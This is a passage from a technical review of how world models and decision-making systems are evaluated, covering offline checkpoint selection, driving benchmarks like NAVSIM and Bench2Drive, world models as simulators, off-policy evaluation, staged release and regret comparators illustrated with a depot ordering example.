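In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a world model on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and used it with a planner to fly the spacecraft. In one set of eight training runs that used the same code and differed only in the random seed, the planner's score rose, peaked and then dropped sharply in five runs, while the prediction loss on held-out data kept improving throughout. With one seed, the final score was about 158 on one type of graphics card and −32 on another.

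Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a statistic that could warn of a collapse using only the model and recorded data. They screened 108 candidates, and none passed a test that corrected for the number tried. The best candidate's rank correlation with performance had an absolute value of 0.82 in the first batch of runs. On twelve new runs, its correlations with the two performance measures were −0.17 and −0.09. In an earlier version of the paper, they had claimed that a different statistic worked, based on a single training run, but they later withdrew the claim.

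Rare events may be part of the difficulty. A crash costs 100 points, but when the model simulated a recorded crash starting 25 steps before it happened, it predicted a loss of only 7 to 10, so the planner's choices depended mainly on the small rewards for a smooth descent. The same underestimate appeared in runs that did not collapse, so it cannot explain why others did. On Reacher, a simpler task in which an arm reaches for a target, none of the eight runs collapsed.

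Two other papers report experiments that changed what models learned to predict. *DRILL* (2026) describes a way to train a robot's world model for the reward that the resulting policy earns. Across five simulators, this produced more successful policies even though the models' pixel errors were larger. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports tests of agents trained to predict their next observation, some of them with mismatched observations as targets. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the mismatched targets made predictions much less accurate, but the agents kept a substantial part of their improvement on the tasks. Prediction training can therefore improve an agent's performance for reasons other than more accurate predictions.

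### Simulated people as training partners

Robots that will work around people often train against simulated people, and developers tend to judge them by how closely the simulated behaviour resembles human data. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested this practice with eight models of highway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. They trained a robot policy against each model, then tested each policy against separately fitted versions of all the models for that task.

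Each similarity metric was scored by the regret of using it to choose a training partner. Regret was measured against the best available partner and scaled so that 0 means choosing that partner and 1 means choosing the worst. One metric, the average KL divergence between human and simulated distributions of features such as speed and acceleration, had a regret of 0.00 on the highway and 1.00 in the handover task.

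The highway model with the lowest average divergence had a crash rate of 63%, yet the policy trained with it was the best or practically as good as the best. The handover model with the lowest divergence produced the worst policy, even though the researchers also thought it looked more human than most. No metric reliably predicted which models would be good partners across both tasks and every way of representing the movements.

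Policies trained against five other driver models did better against a standard car-following model than the policy trained against that model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult drivers may help a policy cope with more, within limits. Drivers who accelerated and steered at random were even more difficult, and the policies trained with them did poorly.

These results concern similarity between whole distributions of behaviour, not the probability a model gives to each human action. The tests used no real people. Each policy's overall score is an average over all the simulated partners for its task. On the highway, these include the random drivers, so the measure favours policies that can handle strange behaviour. A developer who cares only about ordinary traffic might rank the partners differently.

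### Driving: distance from a human's path

Driving research has the most systems with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance from the human driver's path. It is not a likelihood, because it uses a single path and ignores the probability the planner assigned to that path.

As with the training loss in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, squared distance is equivalent to log loss if a model predicts a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of fixed width. With the curve centred on μ and a width of σ in every direction, the log loss on the true position x is

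−log q(x) = ‖x − μ‖² / (2σ²) + a constant.

The match requires the same σ for every model and every situation. It no longer holds if a model can use a larger σ at a junction than on a straight road, or can predict two separate paths.

Suppose half of human drivers pass 2 metres to the left of the centre of a parked lorry and half pass 2 metres to the right. A plan to go left is off by either 0 or 4 metres, which averages 2. A plan to drive straight into the lorry is always off by 2 metres, so both plans have the same average displacement error. The crash has the lower average squared error, at 4 compared with 8 for going left. Log loss would be lowest for a model that gives each side a 50% chance.

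In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes. Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and a red-light violation by 0.7, so a car that finishes the route but commits both infractions scores 42.

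Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven methods (p = 0.43). A useful error measure should have a correlation near −1, which would mean that methods with lower error consistently had higher driving scores. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score.

This is weak evidence that displacement error is useless. With seven methods, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.79 in size to reach the usual 5% level of significance, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. The data are also too few to settle the sign of the correlation. Recalculated from the seven pairs of numbers in the paper, it is −0.14, not −0.36, and it becomes +0.37 without TCP, the method with by far the largest error and the lowest driving score. A positive correlation would mean that methods with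 larger errors tend to have higher driving scores.

Earlier work also suggests that good prediction scores may not mean good driving. Wang and colleagues report that the method that won the open-loop part of a 2023 planning competition did poorly in closed-loop tests. Another group showed that a simple network could match the best displacement errors on a popular data set using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

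### Driving: a score based on rules

NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark with recorded traffic, produced a much stronger correlation. Its score for a planned path is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. If every part runs from 0 to 1, a car that stays still, safely and comfortably, scores 7/12, or about 0.58.

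Across eight methods, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the driving score (p = 0.002). An approximate 95% interval is about 0.5 to 0.98. The displacement comparison used a different set of methods and a stricter version of the driving score, but three methods appear in both. NAVSIM ranks these three in the same order as the closed-loop results, while displacement error reverses that order.

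The NAVSIM score checks a plan against constraints and rewards progress, rather than measuring prediction accuracy in the ordinary sense. Its success supports the general idea of scoring what a plan would do, and shows that a task-based score can be informative without a closed-loop test. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. But the collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, which made it hard to distinguish the methods by them.

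The main disagreement between the two rankings concerns SafeDrive, which came third of eight on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive:

| Method | NAVSIM score | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

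Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution. SafeDrive has the best safety scores of all eight methods but makes less progress than the two leading ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a hesitant car loses points in simulation for driving slowly or running out of time. A small delay could also grow over a long route, for example if the car misses a green light and then waits through a full red one.

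The numbers do not fit this explanation well. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt scored higher than SafeDrive in simulation despite making less progress on NAVSIM. According to the paper, the version of the driving score used for these eight methods reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it, and it relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive beat both methods on every part of the NAVSIM score in the table, so any formula that rewards each part would still rank it above them. Either something that NAVSIM does not measure lowered SafeDrive's score in simulation, or the result was due to chance. A count of the penalties SafeDrive received in simulation would help to decide between the two.

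Chance could well explain why SafeDrive's driving score was 7 points below Hydra-NeXt's. Wang and colleagues ran no driving tests of their own. They combined results from other papers, most of which probably came from single closed-loop runs, and estimate that the driving score varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model. The methods also differ in their sensors, network designs and training data. In a wider survey, Guan and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming good driving performance report at least one score on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

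### Driving models at increasing scale

The best evidence for likelihood comes from the self-driving company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of a single design on about 447,000 hours of driving. The 84 models in their main analysis had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model predicted movements as a sequence of discrete tokens, as a language model predicts words, and was trained to minimise log loss, so its score is a true likelihood.

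To test the models in closed loop, the researchers briefly retrained them to follow a route and ran 30-second simulations. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and some reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths, and the system chose one that was close to the others on average, with an adjustable preference for progress. The number of failed scenarios fell as a power law in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), down to a floor that more compute would not remove:

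failures = a × C^b + K, with b negative.

The log loss fell similarly. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they compared models that differed in many ways at once.

Two features of the test make agreement between prediction scores and driving performance more likely. First, a scenario counted as a failure if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the test partly measured imitation, which the models were trained to do. Second, the researchers adjusted the preference for progress separately for each model so that all were about equally assertive. This removed one reason similar predictors can drive differently.

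The comparison also varies compute, and more compute lowers both the loss and the number of failures. It therefore does not show whether the model with the lower loss drives better when two models have had equal compute. A developer choosing between two candidates of the same size usually needs to know this.

An earlier scaling study seems to contradict Waymo's. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one design on data sets of 10,000 to 4 million driving demonstrations. Displacement error closely followed a power law (r = −0.963 on logarithmic scales), falling by about 12% with each doubling of the data, but the closed-loop score did not follow one.

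The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zheng and colleagues' closed-loop score combines safety, comfort, rule-following, efficiency and navigation. All five improved overall as the data grew. Efficiency and navigation rose steadily, rule-following rose unevenly, and gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. When such gains slow, the combined score can fail to fit a power law even though it is still improving.

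Zheng and colleagues note that efficiency and navigation relate directly to learning the recorded paths, whereas the training loss doesn't explicitly represent traffic rules. This fits Waymo's result, since Waymo counted departures from human progress as failures. In both studies, the closed-loop measures closest to imitation improved most regularly with scale. Zheng and colleagues' closed-loop test was small, with 100 reconstructed scenes compared with 1,300 demonstrations in the open-loop test, and they say they had not fully matched the two settings.

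### Video quality and the effects of actions

Some world models generate video of what a robot would see after a proposed action. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such video helps an agent act. At each decision, the agent proposed several plans, the world model generated a video of each, and the agent picked a plan and carried it out in a simulated environment. The tasks were recognising a partly hidden object, navigating to the place shown in a photograph, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

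Adding a world model usually helped. In the recognition task, an agent based on a vision-language model succeeded in 50.3% of episodes without a world model and in 64.8% with the best video generator. With a robot arm, the success rate of the same kind of agent rose from 44.5% to 46.5% with the best world model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance over 200 episodes.

Visual quality did not reliably predict success. Zhang and colleagues measured it with two automatic scores trained to match human preferences, one for beauty and one for image quality. A generator can score well on both while showing the wrong consequences of an action. Yu and colleagues consider judging world models by such scores another case of objective mismatch.

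Controllability, as Zhang and colleagues define it, had a clearer positive correlation with success in the recognition task. They calculated it by comparing the predicted images with those the agent would actually have seen, using a standard measure of how similar two images look. It is therefore a prediction score, although neither it nor the visual quality score is a likelihood. The finding supports judging a world model by whether it predicts the effects of actions rather than by how good its video looks.

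Further training on pairs of actions and observations raised the score of one generator, Wan2.1, from 58.3% to 62.6% in the recognition task. The retrained version also received a panoramic view and received actions directly instead of as text, so better prediction may not account for the whole gain.

The planner also affected the success rate. With another generator, SVD, increasing the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 raised the success rate from 53.4% to 61.0%. The world model stayed the same, so no score of its predictions could have reflected the improvement.

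### Does the link hold within a family of models?

Baniodeh and colleagues' explanation suggests that prediction scores can rank models only when the models share a design. The Waymo study tested just one design and drew the contrast with other designs from earlier papers, although Wang and colleagues credit it with showing that the relationship between scores and performance does not hold across designs. The other experiments allow a broader check of the rule.

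| Study | What differed between models | Prediction or open-loop score | Did a better score go with better performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Repeated training with one algorithm | Likelihood | Loosely on high-reward runs, no clear trend on full-range data |
| Cheung and He | Amount of extra training | Squared error | At first, then no measurable link |
| Smolyanskiy and Shock | Mainly random seed and hardware | Held-out prediction loss | No |
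| Baniodeh and colleagues | Compute and model size | Likelihood | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Amount of data | Displacement error | Partly |
| Jiang and colleagues | Design | Similarity to human behaviour | Not consistently |
| Wang and colleagues | Design | Displacement error | No clear link |
| Wang and colleagues | Design | NAVSIM score | Yes, in eight methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | Design and further training | Visual quality | Not reliably |
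| Zhang and colleagues | Design and further training | Controllability | Yes |

Similarity between systems does not reliably determine whether a score tracks their performance. Smolyanskiy and Shock's runs shared a design and a data set, yet the prediction loss did not signal the collapse. The NAVSIM score, which is not a prediction score, ranked quite different designs well.

Whether better prediction comes with better performance seems to depend more on the size of the difference between models than on whether they share a design. Waymo's models spanned more than a hundredfold range of compute, and Cheung and He's first pass of extra training removed a third of the error. Changes that large improved both prediction and performance. Among models that already predict well, the remaining differences in score may reflect differences in prediction that do not change any decision, as at the depot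 once the estimated chance of a surge is above 0.33%.

It also matters whether the score reflects the errors that harm task performance. This could explain why controllability did better than visual quality and why NAVSIM did better than displacement error. This rule is harder to apply because a developer has to know which errors those are before choosing the score.

Only the studies by Lambert and colleagues and by Baniodeh and colleagues used likelihood, and each compared models within a single family. The experiments that compared different designs used other prediction measures, partly because many planners output a single path without a probability, and because likelihoods are not comparable when models divide up the possible actions differently. The experimental case against using likelihood to compare designs therefore rests mostly on analogy with those other measures. Within a design,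 the evidence is mixed enough that Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a small amount of closed-loop testing of the candidate models before choosing one.

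## Getting data on how a system behaves when it acts

A held-out data set records the results of someone else's actions, so even a small closed-loop test needs other data to show what follows from the system's own actions. An evaluator can simulate the results, estimate them from the logs of a different policy, or run the system and record what happens. Each method introduces its own kind of error into whichever of the four measures the evaluator calculates.

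### Simulated surroundings

The simplest simulator replays a recording. This is accurate only if the system's actions cannot affect the recorded quantities, as is true of demand at the depot.

A reactive simulator includes rules for how customers or other drivers respond to the system's actions. Guan and colleagues conclude that reactive driving simulators can test interaction and recovery from mistakes. On their own, such simulators cannot show that the results hold on real roads, particularly in rare situations. If a generative model supplies both the camera images and the behaviour of other drivers, each needs separate checks.

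A wrong rule in a simulator can reverse a result. Suppose the depot's simulator produces surges on 0.2% of days instead of 1%. Ordering 100 then costs 0.002 × 60,000 = 120 a day and ordering 300 costs 0.998 × 200 = 199.6, so the wrong order looks better. Running the simulator for longer reduces the random error in these estimates but doesn't correct the surge rate.

Errors also compound over a simulated run, as they do in behaviour cloning, because once the run departs from what would really have happened, it may never return.

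### Learned world models as test environments

Physics simulators take a lot of work to build and calibrate, so some researchers train world models on robot video and let policies act inside them. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers trained five versions of a robot policy on between 10% and 100% of the available data, so that the versions differed in ability. Each version acted inside a world model, which generated video of the results, and a vision-language model judged whether the robot had completed its task. Shang and colleagues then compared the success rates with those from RoboTwin, a physics simulator.

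*BWM* (2026), which introduces another world model, lists the correlations on this benchmark. The intervals below are approximate and based on only five policies.

| World model | Correlation with the physics simulator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| BWM | 0.978 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| WoW | 0.959 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| RoboScape | 0.863 | −0.08 to 0.99 |
| IRASim | 0.658 | −0.53 to 0.97 |
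| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | −0.70 to 0.96 |

The best models clearly track the simulator, but there are too few data to tell most of the models apart. The correlations are between success rates, not rankings, and a constant bias would not lower them. Shang and colleagues found such a bias in both models they discuss, Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which gave consistently higher success rates than the simulator. A developer could still use Ctrl-World to pick the best of the five policies, but not to estimate how often that policy fails.

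*PrimeSim* (2026) reports that its world model ranked eight policies in the same order as a physics simulator did, with an average gap of 2.8 percentage points in success rate. A second world model, included for comparison, underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, so the bias does not always favour the policy. Errors that large are a serious problem for a developer choosing among the strongest policies.

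Estimates that agree with a physics simulator can still be wrong about the real world. In *BWM*'s tests on a physical robot, one policy succeeded in 50.7% of trials over six tasks, while estimates from three existing world models were between 78% and 93%. Ctrl-World's estimates had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real results across the six tasks, though the table compares results across policies rather than tasks.

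Much of the optimism seems to come from training on successful runs. Adding failed runs to the training data of *BWM*'s own model lowered its estimated success rate from 87.3% to 58.7%, and its average error per task from 36.7 to 14.7 points. Each success rate came from 25 trials, so even a perfect model would show an average error of about 11 points by chance. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a world model that showed completed tasks after failed grasps. According to *GroundedDream* (2026), this optimism inflates the estimates for weak policies most, which makes the differences between policies look smaller. A demand model trained only on days when the depot met every order would also be too optimistic.

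Some results on real robots are better. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a world model's ranking of eight policies closely matched a leaderboard of real-robot tests. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies. However, the world model received recorded sequences of actions, so the policies never had to respond to its errors, as they would in a closed-loop test.

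Reducing computation can also change how a world model ranks policies. World models of this type usually generate each image in several refinement steps. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), cutting these to two steps made some world models reverse the real ranking of two robot policies, while others kept it.

Surveys from 2026 are cautious about treating world models as simulators. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 200 papers and concluded that world models can replace simulators under restricted conditions but that "in the strict sense it remains a critical step away". Two of their findings matter particularly for the four measures:

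- Only 6 of 163 systems let a user query the state of objects, such as their position or mass. To check a rule like "stay a metre away from people", an evaluator usually has to estimate the distance from generated images, which adds another error.
- Few papers report whether a run can be repeated exactly, or how much results vary between runs. Without this, an evaluator cannot tell whether a changed score reflects a change in the policy or chance.

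*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) counts 160 benchmarks for robots and world models, of which only four turn a model's predictions into actions and score the outcome. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier benchmark to physical robots. It reports gains in simulation from training policies inside world models, but "severe reality gaps" in tasks with sustained contact and in transfer to real robots.

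A simulator that has evaluated past policies well may still misjudge new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A policy trained inside the simulator is especially likely to exploit such a flaw.

### Digital twins

A digital twin simulates a particular live operation, and its owners keep it up to date with data from that operation. Whether the twin can test rare conditions depends on how it generates them.

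Suppose the depot's twin draws each simulated day at random from the last 90 days of records. About 40% of 90-day records contain no surge. A twin built on one of those will never simulate a surge, however long it runs, and its estimated cost of ordering 100 will be zero. Frequent updates do not help, because most new days have no surge either.

The twin can be used to test rare conditions if someone inserts them and the twin's rules still hold under them. For example, an evaluator can insert a day with demand for 300 units and find that ordering 100 costs 60,000. Such results are enough to calculate the worst case among the inserted conditions. Calculating average regret and violation rates also requires knowing how often surges occur, which the twin cannot provide.

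The twin's rules matter more as the inserted condition gets further from the record. The cost of one surge is simple arithmetic, but the result of simulating a month of surges during a supplier shortage depends on how the supplier would ration its customers. If the supplier has never had to ration, the result depends on what the twin's designer assumed it would do.

### Logs from a different policy

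Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from the logs of an old one. The standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to runs that the new policy would have produced more often. With n logged runs of H steps, the estimated cost of the new policy π is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) × [w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ].

C_i is the total cost of run i, and its weight w_i is the product, over all H steps, of

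π(a_t | h_t) / π₀(a_t | h_t).

Here π₀ is the policy that produced the logs, a_t is the action at step t, and h_t is everything observed up to then. A run that the new policy would produce twice as often as the old one counts double. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the evaluator doesn't need a simulator.

The estimate is right on average if three conditions hold. First, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. A depot that has always ordered 100 has no data on ordering 300. Second, the evaluator must know the old policy's probabilities. Third, the logs must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) relates this third assumption to causal inference.

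The third condition is easy to break. Suppose a manager orders 300 whenever a customer phones to warn of a surge, and 100 otherwise. If the warnings are always right, every day in the log has a cost of zero. Without a record of the calls, importance weighting would estimate that both standing orders cost nothing, when they would cost 600 and 198 a day.

Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate becomes unreliable for long runs. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random, with equal probability, and the new policy never chooses at random. The chance that a logged run matches the new policy for 20 steps is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A matching run gets a weight of 1,048,576 and every other run gets a weight of zero. With a million logged runs, there is a 39% chance that none match, in which case the estimated cost is zero. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true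 cost would take about 105 million runs, even if every run had the same cost.

### Remedies for extreme weights

An evaluator can limit the weights by capping them, by raising the old policy's probability to a power below 1 (*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, 2026), or by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of runs. All three methods reduce variance but introduce bias, so an evaluator who uses them is assuming that the large weights did not matter much. In the 20-step example, a cap of 1,000 would shrink the average estimate to about a thousandth of the true cost. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) warns that limiting the weights can also make the old and new data look better matched than they are.

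A more powerful remedy weights individual steps instead of whole runs. The weight becomes

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_π₀(s, a),

where d is the share of steps that a policy spends in state s taking action a. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) credits this idea with breaking the "curse of horizon". If the depot's old policy had ordered 100 or 300 at random, every day with an order of 300 would get a weight of 2 when evaluating a standing order of 300. Half of all logged days would be usable, however long the run.

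This remedy assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. If past shortages drive customers away, for example, the depot's state must include the number of customers who remain. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that, without this assumption, the variance of general methods grows exponentially with the horizon. The old policy must also have visited the states that the new one will reach. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that more logs from the old policy alone may not fix a gap in coverage.

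Another option is to learn a world model from the logs and run the new policy in it, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes for language-model agents. This avoids the weights but brings back simulator error. Avoiding the weights is appealing for language models because each word or word fragment counts as an action, and even a short answer has more than 20.

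An evaluator can also estimate something easier, such as the effect of a small change to the current policy. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* discusses this approach, which can work with data from short experiments. The paper also mentions using an early outcome in place of a late one, which works only if the early outcome captures the policy's whole long-term effect.

An evaluator can use logs to estimate regret if the logs cover both the policy and the comparator. The evaluator can also estimate violation rates by replacing each run's cost with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Logs are less suited to assessing stability, which often requires long runs, and they cannot provide a worst case for conditions that never occurred.

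### Live operation

Live operation needs no simulator or access to the system's weights, but it is slow and any harm is real. Human intervention also makes it harder to measure the policy's own violation rate. Suppose the depot's system always orders 100, and staff notice four in five surges in time to raise the order. Shortages then occur on 0.2% of days, which is the correct violation rate for the system together with its staff, but the policy alone would have caused shortages on 1% of days. Counting every intervention as a prevented failure overstates the policy's violation rate if staff sometimes step in unnecessarily. To find out what would have happened without the intervention, an evaluator has to simulate the rest of the run.

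Shadow running avoids the harm by leaving the old system or the staff in control while the new system receives live data and proposes actions. This shows whether the software can handle current data and how often its proposals differ from the existing policy's actions. It is still open-loop evaluation, because each proposal responds to a situation that the old system or the staff created.

The proposals can therefore be misleading. Suppose unsold stock now carries over, and the new policy orders enough each evening to bring stock up to 300. In shadow mode, the old policy orders 100 and sells out every ordinary day, so the new policy proposes ordering 300 every evening, or 9,000 units over 30 ordinary days. If it were in control, it would order 300 on the first evening and 100 each evening after, for a total of 3,200.

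Staged release puts the new system in control of a small part of the operation and expands its control only if the results are acceptable. This limits both the harm from a bad policy and the evidence about it. Suppose a company with 50 depots tests a policy that always orders 100. In a 30-day trial at one depot, there is a 74% chance that no surge occurs and the policy looks perfect. If surges at different depots are independent, that chance falls to 22% with five depots and is negligible with all 50, but running the policy at all 50 costs an average of 20,100 a day more than ordering 300 would.

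| Measure | Shadow running | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Only if actions do not affect later situations and the evaluator can calculate what each proposal would have cost | Yes, against the old policy, if the company assigns sites to the two policies at random |
| Stability | No, because proposals have no effect on later situations | Yes, for disturbances that occur during the trial |
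| Violation rate | Only for violations visible in the proposal, such as an order above a cap | Yes, with enough exposure |
| Worst-case performance | No, though it may reveal dangerous proposals | Only the highest cost so far, which the true worst case may exceed |

A comparison between sites can also mislead if the sites affect each other. If all 50 depots share a supplier, one depot can easily get 300 units when the others order 100, but the supplier may be unable to send 300 to every depot.

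### Software updates

Updating a system changes its policy, so data collected before the update come from a different policy. If the new version makes a different decision on 5% of steps, independently at each step, about 36% of 20-step runs would contain no changed decisions, compared with only 0.6% of 100-step runs.

The unchanged runs are also a biased sample. If an update alters how a car drives in heavy rain, the runs it leaves unchanged are mostly those in dry weather. Evaluators can find the affected runs by feeding the old observations to the new version and checking where its decisions differ, but they still need new evidence about what happens after those decisions.

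Data that do not depend on the system's actions remain useful after an update. The depot's demand record, for example, is as useful as before if demand has not changed. But evidence about how customers, suppliers or staff respond to the system has to build up again. If the depot updated its software every 30 days, about three in four versions would be replaced without ever running during a surge.

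## Regret and the choice of comparator

At the depot, always ordering 100 has a regret of 402 a day compared with always ordering 300, and 600 a day compared with a planner who knows tomorrow's demand. Both figures are correct, so a regret figure means little without a named comparator. Dai and colleagues list regret first among their measures but do not specify a comparator.

### Comparators that know more or less

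Suppose a system takes actions a₁ to a_T over T steps, and c_t(a) is the cost of action a at step t. Its regret is

R_T = E[c₁(a₁) + … + c_T(a_T)] − min [c₁(y₁) + … + c_T(y_T)],

where the minimum is over every sequence y₁ to y_T that the comparator may use, and E averages over any randomness in the system's choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call the set of permitted sequences the competitor class.

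The most common class contains only sequences that repeat one action, so the comparator is the best fixed action in hindsight. Researchers who study learning from experience usually look for methods whose regret against this comparator grows more slowly than T, so that average regret per step tends to zero. If the class contains every possible sequence, the comparator is the best sequence in hindsight. At the depot, that means ordering 300 before each surge and 100 before all other days, which incurs no cost.

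Both comparators use information that no real policy has. An evaluator can instead compare the system with the best policy that has the same information as the system. At the depot, that policy is to order 300 every evening, because nothing in the records helps to predict the next surge.

| Comparator | Its average cost per day | Regret of ordering 100 | Regret of ordering 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
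| Best sequence in hindsight | 0 | 600 | 198 |
| Best fixed order in hindsight, over 100 days | 125 | 475 | 73 |
| Best policy with the same information | 198 | 402 | 0 |

The best fixed order in hindsight costs less than 198 a day on average because some 100-day periods have no surge, and an order of 100 then costs nothing. Periods without a surge become rarer as the horizon grows, so over 1,000 days the regret of ordering 300 against this comparator is only about 0.4 a day. Its regret against the best sequence stays at 198 a day over any horizon.

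In every row, ordering 300 is better by 402, so the comparator does not affect the choice between these two policies. The comparator matters when someone reads one figure alone. A manager who hears that the depot has a regret of 198 a day might pay for a search for a better ordering rule, although none exists. The 198 is the most that a perfect daily forecast of surges would be worth.

### When the environment responds

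The formula above assumes that the cost of an action does not depend on earlier actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example where the environment does not react to the learner, and the stock market as one where other traders do.

Suppose the depot's supplier sends 300 units only if the depot also ordered 300 the evening before, and otherwise sends 100. The depot has always ordered 100. To calculate its standard regret, an evaluator changes each evening's order to 300 but leaves the earlier orders as they were. The supplier still sends 100 each time, so the cost stays the same and the regret is zero. Always ordering 300 also has zero standard regret, because 300 is already the cheaper order given that policy's own history. The two policies therefore have the same standard regret, even though always ordering 100 costs 600 a day and always ordering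 300 costs 198 a day from the second day on.

Arora and colleagues' alternative, policy regret, lets the cost at each step depend on all the actions so far:

E[c₁(a₁) + … + c_T(a₁, …, a_T)] − min [c₁(y₁) + … + c_T(y₁, …, y_T)].

The comparator now faces the responses that its own actions would have caused. In the supplier example, always ordering 100 has a policy regret of 402 a day from the second day onward.

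Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can even reduce its standard regret by making the environment worse. If some action causes every action to incur the maximum loss at the next step, a learner that keeps taking it does badly, but its regret stops growing because every alternative in the comparison incurs the same loss.

No method can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which one particular first action leads to the maximum loss at every later step, whatever the learner does next. For any learner, such an environment can be built around an action the learner might take first, so the learner's expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, even though its standard regret is zero.

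Better results are possible if the environment responds only to the last few actions. The learner can then hold each action for a block of steps longer than the environment's memory and learn from the block's average loss. With a fixed number of actions, Arora and colleagues show that policy regret over T steps then grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for standard regret. Ignoring constants, over a million steps this gives a policy regret of 10,000, compared with a standard regret of 1,000. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to opponents who adapt to a learner's recent policies.

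Policy regret is harder to compute than standard regret because a record of one policy rarely shows how customers or suppliers would have responded to another. The evaluator needs a simulator, logs that cover the comparator policy, or a separate trial of that policy.

### Short trials can reverse the result

Even with a suitable comparator, regret estimated from a trial can have the wrong sign. Suppose an evaluator tests both standing orders on the same 100 days of demand. If there are k surges, the estimated daily regret of ordering 100 relative to ordering 300 is 602k − 200.

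| Surges in 100 days | Probability | Estimated regret of ordering 100, per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | −200 |
| One | 37% | 402 |
| Two or more | 26% | 1,004 or more |

The estimates average 402, so the method is unbiased. But 37% of trials contain no surges, and in those the worse policy looks better by exactly 200 every day. The estimated standard error is then zero, so an evaluator relying on the usual check for sampling error would report the wrong answer as certain.

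A longer trial can be more likely to rank the policies wrongly. Over 300 days, the worse policy looks better only if there is no surge, which has a probability of 4.9%. Over 365 days, it also looks better if there is exactly one surge, because ordering 300 wastes 72,800 on the other 364 days, while the surge costs the worse policy 60,000. This raises the probability of the wrong result to 12%.

The evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by calculating the cost of each order on each kind of day, which leaves only the surge rate uncertain. A hundred days without a surge are compatible with surge rates of up to about 3%. The larger order becomes cheaper on average at a rate of only 0.33%, so such a trial should not settle the choice.

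### Regret from a prediction

Many systems first predict the unknown numbers in an optimisation problem, such as travel times, and then use a solver to find the best plan for those predictions. Researchers call this "predict-then-optimize". In their survey, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, define the regret of a prediction ĉ, when the true values are c, as

f(x*(ĉ), c) − f(x*(c), c).

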